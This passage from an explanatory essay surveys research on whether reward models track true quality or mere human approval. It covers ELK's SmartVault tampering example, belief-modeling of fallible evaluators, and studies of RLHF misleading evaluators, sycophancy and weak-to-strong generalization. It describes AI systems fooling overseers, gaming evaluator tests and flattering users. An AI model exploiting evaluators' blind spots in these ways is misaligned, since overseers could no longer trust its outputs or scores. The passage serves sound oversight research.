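Standard training failed in all four situations, and modeling the evaluator's beliefs fixed three of them. In theory, ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases. The method failed in the first, and the researchers attribute its correct result in the second to luck. So it worked dependably only in the NumPy cases, where the feedback and the beliefs are enough to determine the returns. These toy problems with one artificial evaluator illustrate the theorem but don't show how well anyone could model real people.

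Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can pick the true return function out of those that fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which modeling the evaluators' beliefs can even lead to worse behavior than standard training does, because the algorithm may pick a wrong return function that fits.

### A vulnerability that no one notices

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a story is scary or a program is simple, because it's hard to imagine a real evaluator assigning a probability to every possible trajectory. An output's true return is the sum, over all features, of the amount of each feature times how much people like or dislike it. The evaluator's score is the same sum, but with the amounts the evaluator *believes* are there.

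This also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it all, such as someone who reads every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct. To keep the mathematics simple, Lang and Forré mostly let the evaluator give numerical scores instead of comparisons.

One of the paper's examples is code review, where the four features that matter are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator reviews four blocks of code. The feature columns below are the paper's matrix E, which shows what the evaluator believes. The scores are made up for illustration.

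| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability. Its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator misses it and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1).

A developer who knows this matrix can solve for most of the rewards. Block 4 shows that the reward for validity is 3. The reward for syntax errors is then −2, because block 1 requires −2 + 3 = 1, and block 2 shows that the reward for simplicity is 1. Block 3 provides a check, since 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 0, as observed.

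The reward for a vulnerability, v, has no effect on these equations because its column contains only zeros. Block 4 is truly worth −7 if v is −10 and 13 if v is +10, but the evaluator gives it a 3 in either case, no matter how many times they are asked. A reward model that encourages vulnerabilities therefore fits the feedback as well as one that penalizes them.

Now add a fifth block, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice:

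| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 |

Since v + 3 = −7, v must be −10, which resolves the ambiguity. The developer can now also correct the score for block 4 from the 3 the evaluator gave it to the −7 it deserves by the evaluator's own standards. In this case, feedback from a fallible evaluator yields the right answer about an output the evaluator misjudged. The argument against behavioral tests seemed to rule this out, so it matters which assumptions made it possible.

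### The conditions that close the gap

The calculation required the developer to know both the features and the evaluator's beliefs. It also required the reward to be linear in the features, and the beliefs to cover every combination of features that could occur.

Besides listing the features, someone or something must measure them in every output, including the uncheckable ones. The developer could correct the score for block 4 only because they knew it contained a vulnerability that the evaluator didn't know about. A better reviewer or a scanning tool might detect familiar kinds of vulnerability, but then someone could check the block after all. For a ten-year research plan, nobody could write a complete list of the relevant features, let alone measure them.

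Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a highly capable AI model, partly because researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find human-readable features in such models. The developer wouldn't have to spell out the human features. It would be enough for some linear translation from the model's features to the human ones to exist and to match what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal, without experiments.

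Linearity means that each unit of a feature adds the same amount of reward wherever it occurs. This is plausible as an approximation but often false in detail. A vulnerability matters less in a script that someone will run once and delete than in a bank's login page. Developers could add "vulnerability in a login page" as a separate feature, but then they would need feedback on it too.

Lang and Forré point out that the reward is always linear if its only feature is "goodness", but measuring that feature would require already knowing how good every output is. The assumptions about features and linearity have to be judged together, because finer features are more likely to make the reward linear but are harder to measure.

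These two conditions are the assumptions about generalization. They let the developer apply the −10 from block 5, where the evaluator noticed the vulnerability, to block 4, where the evaluator didn't. They also supply the link between checkable and uncheckable outputs that is missing according to step 4 of the argument against behavioral tests. Feedback can test linearity only on combinations of features that evaluators believe they are seeing, as block 3 did. If the reward could be any function of the features, a rival like R′ would again be possible.

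The condition on beliefs is a claim about the evaluators, and developers can investigate it to some extent, for example by asking reviewers what they noticed. But they can't infer the beliefs from the scores alone. A reviewer who hates vulnerabilities but missed this one could give block 4 a score of 3, and so could a reviewer who saw it and didn't care.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the related problem of inferring what people want from how they act, and argue that no realistic model of human behavior will ever be completely accurate. They also describe a 2018 impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If an algorithm learns a person's goals and a model of their behavior together from one stream of data, and favors the simplest joint explanation, degenerate solutions will always be available that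 fit the data without solving the problem. Developers therefore need some other source of information about evaluators' beliefs.

Lang and Forré propose asking an AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it shares the evaluators' blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their plan, since a model that imitates people's answers may not imitate their beliefs internally. The task is easier when evaluators lack information but not understanding, because developers can then show the model only what the evaluators saw.

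Fortunately, the beliefs needn't be exactly right. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. If ρ is the largest error in B, then for small enough ρ:

size of the error in the returns ≤ ρ × (size of the true returns) × Q

Q depends on B and can be very large if the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish the things that matter. Lang and Forré haven't proved a matching result for features, but the code example shows the same pattern. If the evaluator registers the vulnerability in block 5 at full strength, 1, and the developer assumes 1.05, the developer infers a reward of about −9.5 instead of −10. If the evaluator only vaguely senses the problem, at a strength of 0.1, they give block 5 a score of 2. A developer who assumes 0.15 then infers a reward of about −6.7. The error in the assumed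 belief is 0.05 in both cases, but in the second it makes the inferred reward wrong by a third. Real evaluators are likely to have only vague suspicions about outputs near their horizon, so errors there would distort the inferred reward the most.

Testers have the most control over the coverage condition. Theorem 2.11 in Lang and Forré's paper says there is no ambiguity if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has believed to be present. Consider a block with two vulnerabilities, a simplicity of 1 and a validity of 1. One can build it from the blocks above:

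(2, 0, 1, 1) = 2 × (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 1, 1) − 2 × (0, 0, 0, 1)

Its return must therefore be 2 × (−7) + 4 − 2 × 3 = −16, even if the evaluator never sees it. If developers know nothing in advance about the rewards, this kind of coverage is necessary as well as sufficient. Prior knowledge can replace some of it. A developer who knew that people consider a vulnerability exactly five times as bad as a syntax error could infer the −10 for a vulnerability from the −2 for a syntax error, without block 5. But that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the feedback on the first four blocks.

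Coverage requires evaluators to notice each kind of flaw only some of the time, in combinations that let developers separate its effect from those of other flaws. That seems realistic for ordinary bugs, since the reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues caught some of the inserted bugs, though they missed many. It is much less realistic for kinds of flaw that no available reviewer would recognize.

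Whether two flaws are of the same kind depends on the list of features. If an exotic vulnerability counts simply as a vulnerability, the −10 that developers learned from an obvious one also applies to it. If people would judge it differently, it needs its own column. That column contains only zeros as long as no evaluator notices an exotic vulnerability, so any reward for it fits the feedback.

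## Does the reward model track what is good or what looks good?

Even if the evaluators' feedback contains no information about an exotic vulnerability, the language model inside a reward model may have learned to recognize it from its training text. The score might then depend on the vulnerability itself, or only on whether a reviewer would spot it. The earlier Bayesian example simply assumed a probability of 0.3 for the second possibility, approval-tracking. The best-known argument for taking it seriously comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report information it has learned when people can't check the answer.

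### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. In their example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical defenses. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the defenses well enough, so an AI system does.

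The main part of that system is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good. A second model, effectively a reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that this model rates highly.

Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The video would look perfect, so the search may select those actions.

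The predictor could hardly get this video right without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations, so in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases of knowledge rather than a formal definition. In these cases, the question is about something concrete, the system can use the relevant words as people do, and some feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions. They propose adding a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?"

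The simplest plan is to train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people are sure of the answers. Developers then hope the reporter will also be accurate about tampering that nobody could see. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to work out what is happening and the reporter would only have to put it into words.

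### Two reporters with the same training loss

To see how the plan could fail, they imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "rain" to "wet grass" means that the chance of wet grass depends on whether it rains. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the rest.

The human's net has variables like "the diamond is in the room". The predictor's net may be far larger and have, for example, a variable for what occupies each point in space. Suppose the human thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a theft, and a 1 percent chance that the camera would still show a diamond after one. The video shows a diamond. If a safe diamond always appears on camera, the human's probability that it is safe is

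0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999

The predictor's net also models the camera's circuits. Given this sequence of actions, it assigns a probability of, say, 0.02 to the diamond being safe.

A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's net that corresponds to the human concept and reports its value. It might look through all the locations for the diamond and check whether the right one is inside the vault, and here it would report 0.02. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, repeats the human's calculation, and reports 0.999.

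| What happens | In the training set? | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief tapes a crude photo over the lens | Yes | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief feeds the camera perfect fake images | No | Would be "safe" | Stolen | Safe |

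The training loss is the average distance between the reporter's answers and the labels. In every training case, the human's beliefs are correct. The direct translator outputs the truth and the human simulator outputs what the human believes, so they give the same answers and have the same loss. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor either one. R and R′ were tied in the same way.

Predictable mistakes in the labels would break the tie in the wrong direction, favoring the simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 labels are wrong because a certain reflection always fools people. Each reporter assigns 99 percent probability to its answer, for a loss of 0.01 when the label matches and 4.6 when it doesn't. The simulator matches every label and averages 0.010, while the direct translator misses ten and averages 0.056. Changing its confidence wouldn't help the direct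 translator, because 99 percent minimizes the average loss for a reporter that matches 99 percent of the labels. If the ten mistakes were random, the simulator couldn't predict them, and both reporters would average 0.056.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume perfect labels, which makes the developers' task easier. They then treat the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be consistent, and the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong even though the predictor has the correct information. If the breaker succeeds, the builder needs a new method.

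### Better labels and a better simulator

The builder could look for labels that a simulated observer would get wrong. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results. Christiano and colleagues imagine 100 software flaws in the camera that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer considers three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the case "stolen", so a reporter that copies the observer has a higher loss than the direct translator.

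The breaker replies with a better simulator. Humans could understand the operator's trick, and an observer who had thought of flaw 9 would have found it. So instead of copying a typical observer, the reporter could use human concepts to draw the best conclusions it can from the video. In effect, it checks all 100 flaws. It misses the operator's tricks only when the predictor misses them too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. This reporter and the direct translator would differ only later, if the vault's AI exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

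The builder can then try to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could run experiments and explain the results, and a better-informed operator could set traps that fool the improved simulator. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest and effective. Their counterexample is that science may be a less efficient way to reach the knowledge the predictor got from gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of its parameters. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computing than training one to predict the fold.

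ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the system without one. Within that limit, people might never know as much as the predictor, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed people the limit allows. This counterexample would no longer work if developers were willing to use unlimited resources.

A more speculative plan, imitative generalization, is to skip the slow work of science and search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. But the picture that predicts best might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know how to label a video. ARC calls the problem of matching such a picture to people's ordinary concepts "ontology identification". In 2021, ARC was unsure whether this problem made up 5 percent or 50 percent of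 the remaining difficulty.

As with R′, better labels rule out the old simulator but not a new one that reasons as well as the improved labelers. The two kinds of reporter would agree everywhere only if the labelers could work out everything relevant that the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues therefore turned from richer data to changing which reporter training is more likely to produce, for example by penalizing complexity or computation.

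### Prizes, theorems and a change of direction

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

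One winning idea involved a series of thieves who put up a fake screen faster and faster, in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the event has hardly changed, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. Developers could penalize such jumps between events that the predictor represents in nearly the same way. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the penalty could fall on the direct translator instead.

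Some entrants suggested training the reporter on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to an evaluator who is somewhat more careful than any in the series but can still be fooled by sophisticated tampering.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved further away from training on answers. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* recasts the problem as telling whether a diamond appears on camera because it is really there or because someone has tampered with the picture. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one ARC researcher's personal account of the newer agenda. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why a former ARC researcher became skeptical after working on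 these ideas for more than a year. In a later comment on that series, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that it had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

The latest formal treatment is by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report the system's own best guess. Suppose the question is about a fact Y:

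honest answer = the most probable value of Y, given the system's beliefs and observations

rewarded answer = the most probable value of Y, given the evaluator's observations

An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer that would be rewarded, which makes it a generalization of the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of the systems that do perfectly in training may produce the simulator instead of an honest system.

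The indifference condition plays the same role as step 4 of the argument against behavioral tests, which assumes that nothing else links checkable and uncheckable cases. The paper shows that training on behavioral feedback alone can't guarantee honesty. Despite its title, it doesn't rule out eliciting latent knowledge by other means, and it suggests using evidence from a model's internal workings. It also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address mismatched concepts. The results also apply to systems that aren't agents, so they could cover a model that only gives scores.

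### From reporters to reward models

In a reward model, the score corresponds to the reporter's answer. Intent-tracking corresponds to the direct translator, because the score draws on what the underlying language model represents about the output's quality. Approval-tracking corresponds to the human simulator, because the score predicts the evaluators' verdict. Both rules fit the training labels when the evaluators are right, but approval-tracking fits better when they make predictable mistakes.

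The comparison with the SmartVault is weaker here because a reward model may lack the relevant knowledge. The SmartVault's predictor has to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, but nothing similar forces a reward model to learn whether a ten-year research plan would succeed. Its language model was trained on text that contains a lot about research plans but not the outcome of this one. If the model doesn't represent whether the plan would work, there is no latent knowledge to elicit, and even a perfect direct translator would give an unreliable score. This is a failure of competence. In a failure of reporting, the model's internal state does distinguish good plans from bad ones, but the score depends on how they look.

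Both failures can produce the same scores. Suppose two reward models overrate a program with an exotic vulnerability. The first never learned to recognize that kind of flaw, while the second's internal state changes when the flaw is present but its score doesn't. Building on a more capable language model might fix the first but could make the second worse, because it could predict the reviewers' blind spots more accurately. To capture intent, a reward model must be able to judge the output correctly, and its score must reflect that judgment. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the score needs to be truthful, and honesty is enough only if the model's beliefs are right.

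A reward model's score also combines facts with judgments about how much they matter, whereas ARC limits itself to plain factual questions, such as where the diamond is. A reward model could represent every fact about a program correctly and still give too little weight to security. ARC's reporter is also added to a predictor that already works, while training a reward model usually adjusts the whole language model, which could then lose knowledge that doesn't help it predict labels.

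### Approval and quality in practice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained small models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and check with their own tests. The correct verdicts came from untimed readers for the answers and a larger set of tests for the programs.

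| Task and source of reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort. Some of that model's incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

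In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that training rewards what looks good. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they had no way to tell which answer was right. The language model usually saw only a short piece of it, so it could learn to sound persuasive but could hardly learn to be correct. Chandna and colleagues estimate that the piece was too short to settle the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases.

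Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their findings indicate that the reading results reflect a failure of competence built into the original experiment.

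The programming results hold up somewhat better, although the setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because they had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple ones. The trained model got better at passing such tests but not at programming. This shows how optimizing for an evaluator's habits can mislead the evaluator. The programming task didn't use a learned reward model, so we can't tell from it what one would track.

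In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether publicly available reward models favor sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

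They also worked out what happens when developers train on such scores. If p is the share of replies that agree with the user's mistake before training, then for weak optimization:

change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a language model agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time, agreeing replies score 0.5 higher on average, and β is 0.5. The change is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the model ends up agreeing about 24 percent of the time. If it started at 1 percent, the rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

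Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. They trace the problem to the preference data, citing Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

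This is better evidence that approval affects scores, but it doesn't isolate failures of reporting. A reward model might also favor the user's view because it lacks the right answer, and comparing scores doesn't show which reward models had it. The questions also came from collections with known answers, so anyone could have found the errors by looking up the answers.

Something similar has happened in a widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues caution that the known cases in deployed systems came from optimizing user feedback, which differs from hired labelers' judgments. Researchers know about these cases only because people could recognize the flattery or look up the facts.

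### What a counterexample can show

A critic can accept all of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexamples and still expect ordinary training to produce a direct translator. A counterexample only has to be possible, and training may be more likely to produce one reporter than another with the same loss. Christiano and colleagues left open which reporter gradient descent would find. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent. ARC also concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

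ARC studies the worst case because a method that works on today's systems might fail once they exceed human abilities, and developers might get little warning. It also doubts that real networks will be easier to deal with than tidy Bayes nets. If a method fails in a simple imaginary case, it would be odd to rely on the messiness of real systems to make it work.

But the critic is right that the game doesn't predict what training will do. The theorems by Friedl and colleagues don't either, because real training doesn't reach the highest possible reward. In the example with the misleading reflection, copying the mistakes reduced the average loss by 0.046. Whether that is enough for the model to learn them depends on how hard they are to learn and what else the model could improve with the same training. Human labels contain predictable mistakes, so anyone who gives approval-tracking a probability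 near zero needs evidence that the model won't learn them in training.

Training might also produce a reward model that tracks quality in one subject and approval in another, and its scores alone wouldn't show which one it was tracking. ARC expected a similar mixture when it considered a proposal to train reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors. It expected some reporters to combine direct translation and human simulation, depending on how the predictor stored each piece of knowledge.

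## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Researchers can't grade a reward model on outputs that no one can judge, but they can simulate the problem in a subject where they know the right answers. They treat part of the subject as uncheckable by withholding its answers from training, then use those answers to grade the reward model on that part. The boundary of the withheld part stands in for the limit of what evaluators can check. Good scores on the withheld part, for many different boundaries, would be evidence that accuracy carries over from the kind of cases used in training to other kinds.

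### Withholding the answers

Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021. In it, a language model has learned to predict text in English and French but has seen few translations between them. Developers want it to answer English questions about the grammar, word definitions, and tone of French sentences, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The developers pretend that they can look up grammar and definitions but can't judge tone. They train the model on questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone and have bilingual speakers grade the answers.

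To predict French text well, the model has to pick up on tone, so a wrong answer about tone would suggest a failure to report it more than a failure to detect it. Tone might also be harder to describe than grammar, so a fair test needs a second model trained on all three kinds of question. The difference between the two models' answers about tone shows how much accuracy is lost because of the missing labels.

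Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions wouldn't be enough. He suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. Someone who reads no French can still see that "'en colère' means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question of whether the author is angry or sad. Rejecting such useless answers would leave only honest ones and convincing inventions, and he hoped the model would carry over honesty from grammar and definitions more easily than it would learn to invent. But rewarding plausibility could also make the model's mistakes more plausible.

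He had two worries about such a test. First, honest explanations of French sentences are common in the text that language models learn from, while convincing made-up ones are rare, so the experiment might make honesty look easier than it would be on a subject no human understands. Second, the step to questions that people never get right could be different in kind from the steps developers can practice on. Developers have only a few practice steps, such as going from questions people answer quickly to ones that need careful thought, and from those to ones where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch.

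### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) applied this method to reward models. They trained LLaMA-30B, a language model Meta released in early 2023, to predict which of two replies better follows an instruction, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. They built 69 pairs of task sets, and in each pair they used one set for training and the other for testing.

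Some results were surprisingly good. A reward model trained on Python programming chose the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time. Another, trained on easy Raven's matrices (puzzles about finding the missing piece of a visual pattern), scored 75 percent on much harder ones.

In these experiments, the better reply was usually also the more natural one. In other test sets, the better reply was not the more natural one. In one, the instruction forbids something but mentions that the responder would get $100 for doing it anyway. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often gave the disobedient reply the higher score. They also favored common human misconceptions, and favored accurate replies even when the instruction explicitly asked for an inaccurate one.

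The underlying model could usually have done better. When Clymer and colleagues trained it on up to 650 examples from the test tasks, or from cleaned-up versions of those tasks, it reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on most of them. They caution that even a few hundred examples can teach a model a new skill or a shortcut. Still, in most of these failures, the model seems to have been capable of the right judgment but failed to report it.

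Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, helps predict which mistakes these reward models make but doesn't fully explain why they make them. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that always picks the reply with lower perplexity. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70 percent of the test examples and with the correct answer on only 66 percent. But if it had learned the rule in training, it should have followed it most closely after training on tasks where the rule worked well, and they found only a weak tendency of that kind.

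Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and compared seven training methods. The best method looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good replies from bad, but it still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. They chose these pairs because standard training did badly on them, so 6 in 15 isn't a failure rate for typical tasks.

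Larger models did better on tasks that were only unfamiliar, but on average no better on tests that paired the correct reply with a tempting wrong one. LLaMA-30B is a weak model by current standards, so newer reward models may no longer make these mistakes. The experiment is still a useful warning about method, because someone who had run only the US history test would have concluded that the reward model had learned to judge whether a reply follows instructions.

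### From easy problems to hard ones

Difficulty is the most natural stand-in for whether people can check an output, since easy work is usually easier to check. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that Llama-2-70b answered hard questions about equally well whether the examples in its prompt were easy or hard. There was no difference on two collections of exam questions, though easy examples seemed to help less on grade-school math problems. The paper's explanation is that the model had already learned the material from its original training text, so a few easy examples were enough to bring it out. This result is encouraging, but only about whether a model will report what it already knows.

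*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) extends the idea from answering questions to judging answers. It trains an evaluator on easy problems, where human supervision is good, then uses that evaluator on harder ones, either to pick the best of several solutions or as a reward model in reinforcement learning. Its example is mathematics, which has many solved problems and some famous open ones.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, measured how much worse such an evaluator performs when it is trained without hard problems. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each geometry problem. The simplest way to choose among them was a majority vote on the final number, which a verifier can improve on by giving some votes more weight. The verifier was a second language model trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, which makes it a reward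 model for correctness. Easy problems needed one step in the reference solution, medium ones two or three, and hard ones at least four.

| Verifier's training problems | Test problems | Majority vote | With verifier | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | Easy and medium | 67.4% | 71.0% | 3.6 | 17% |
| Easy and medium | Hard | 42.9% | 46.2% | 3.3 | 9% |
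| Easy, medium and hard | Easy and medium | 67.4% | 69.8% | 2.4 | 11% |
| Easy, medium and hard | Hard | 42.9% | 53.4% | 10.5 | 29% |

The last column divides the gain by the maximum possible with a perfect verifier, which is limited because sometimes none of the 16 solutions had the right answer.

A verifier trained without labels on hard problems still added 3.3 points on them, but including those labels tripled the gain. A verifier trained only on hard problems did about as well on them as the one trained on everything, so the hard labels seem to have mattered more than the amount of data. The 3.3-point gain comes from a single training run and amounts to six more problems solved out of 184. The verifier trained without hard labels also added only 3.6 points on easier problems, so the change in difficulty explains only part of its weak result.

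Developers can't add labels for hard problems that no one can check, and they wouldn't know that they were missing seven points. Transfer can also weaken further on harder problems. On another 441 hard problems, most of which a reference solver had failed to solve, the verifier trained on all three levels achieved only 13 percent of the possible gain, although this test also used a different version of the solution-writing model.

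The labels in this experiment covered only the final number. Yue and Qu used another AI model to audit the reasoning behind 195 solutions with correct answers. For each problem, they chose a solution that the verifier had scored highly. The auditor judged the reasoning sound in only 12 of them. People checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with them all, though about an eighth of its rejections involved details of the diagram that the written problem didn't settle. A verifier can therefore become good at predicting correct numbers while giving high scores to bad arguments. Its success with numbers would be poor evidence that its scores are reliable for results that people can judge only by the argument.

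### Labels from a weaker judge

In the experiments so far, the training labels were mostly right. Near a real horizon, many labels would be wrong. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation by letting a small language model play the part of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. They then calculated

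share of the gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 75 percent, a student that scores 60 percent has recovered none of the gap, and one that scores 67.5 percent has recovered half.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modeling, which used the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20. In the example above, that would be a score of 61.5.

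Some improvements didn't carry over to reward modeling either. On the language tasks, an extra training term that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, raised the recovered share from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the largest difference in model size. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and labeling examples for the next, helped in chess but not in reward modeling.

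The "correct" labels in the reward-modeling test were human raters' choices, so a student that recovered the entire gap would have learned to agree with ordinary raters, even where they are wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well a large model can recover human approval from a small model's imperfect copy of it, which falls short of showing that the large model captures human intent.

Burns and colleagues also found some imitation of the supervisor's mistakes, the analogue of approval-tracking. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy in the reward-modeling test often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the wrong labels. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap, but identifying the peak required the correct labels. With unlimited data, the student should eventually copy its supervisor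 completely.

However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. If that pattern held for human mistakes, more capable reward models would be safer in this respect. Burns and colleagues warn that it may not, because their large models might have had no ready-made way to predict a small model's errors, while a future model that has read a vast amount of human writing will probably be good at predicting people's. They also tested subjects that people understand and write about, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

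Later theory supports part of this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and training must stop before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is also lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree.

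Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to use what a small model has learned without copying its weaknesses. They compare the small model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and reward a larger model according to the change:

reward for a step = log(its probability after training) − log(its probability before)

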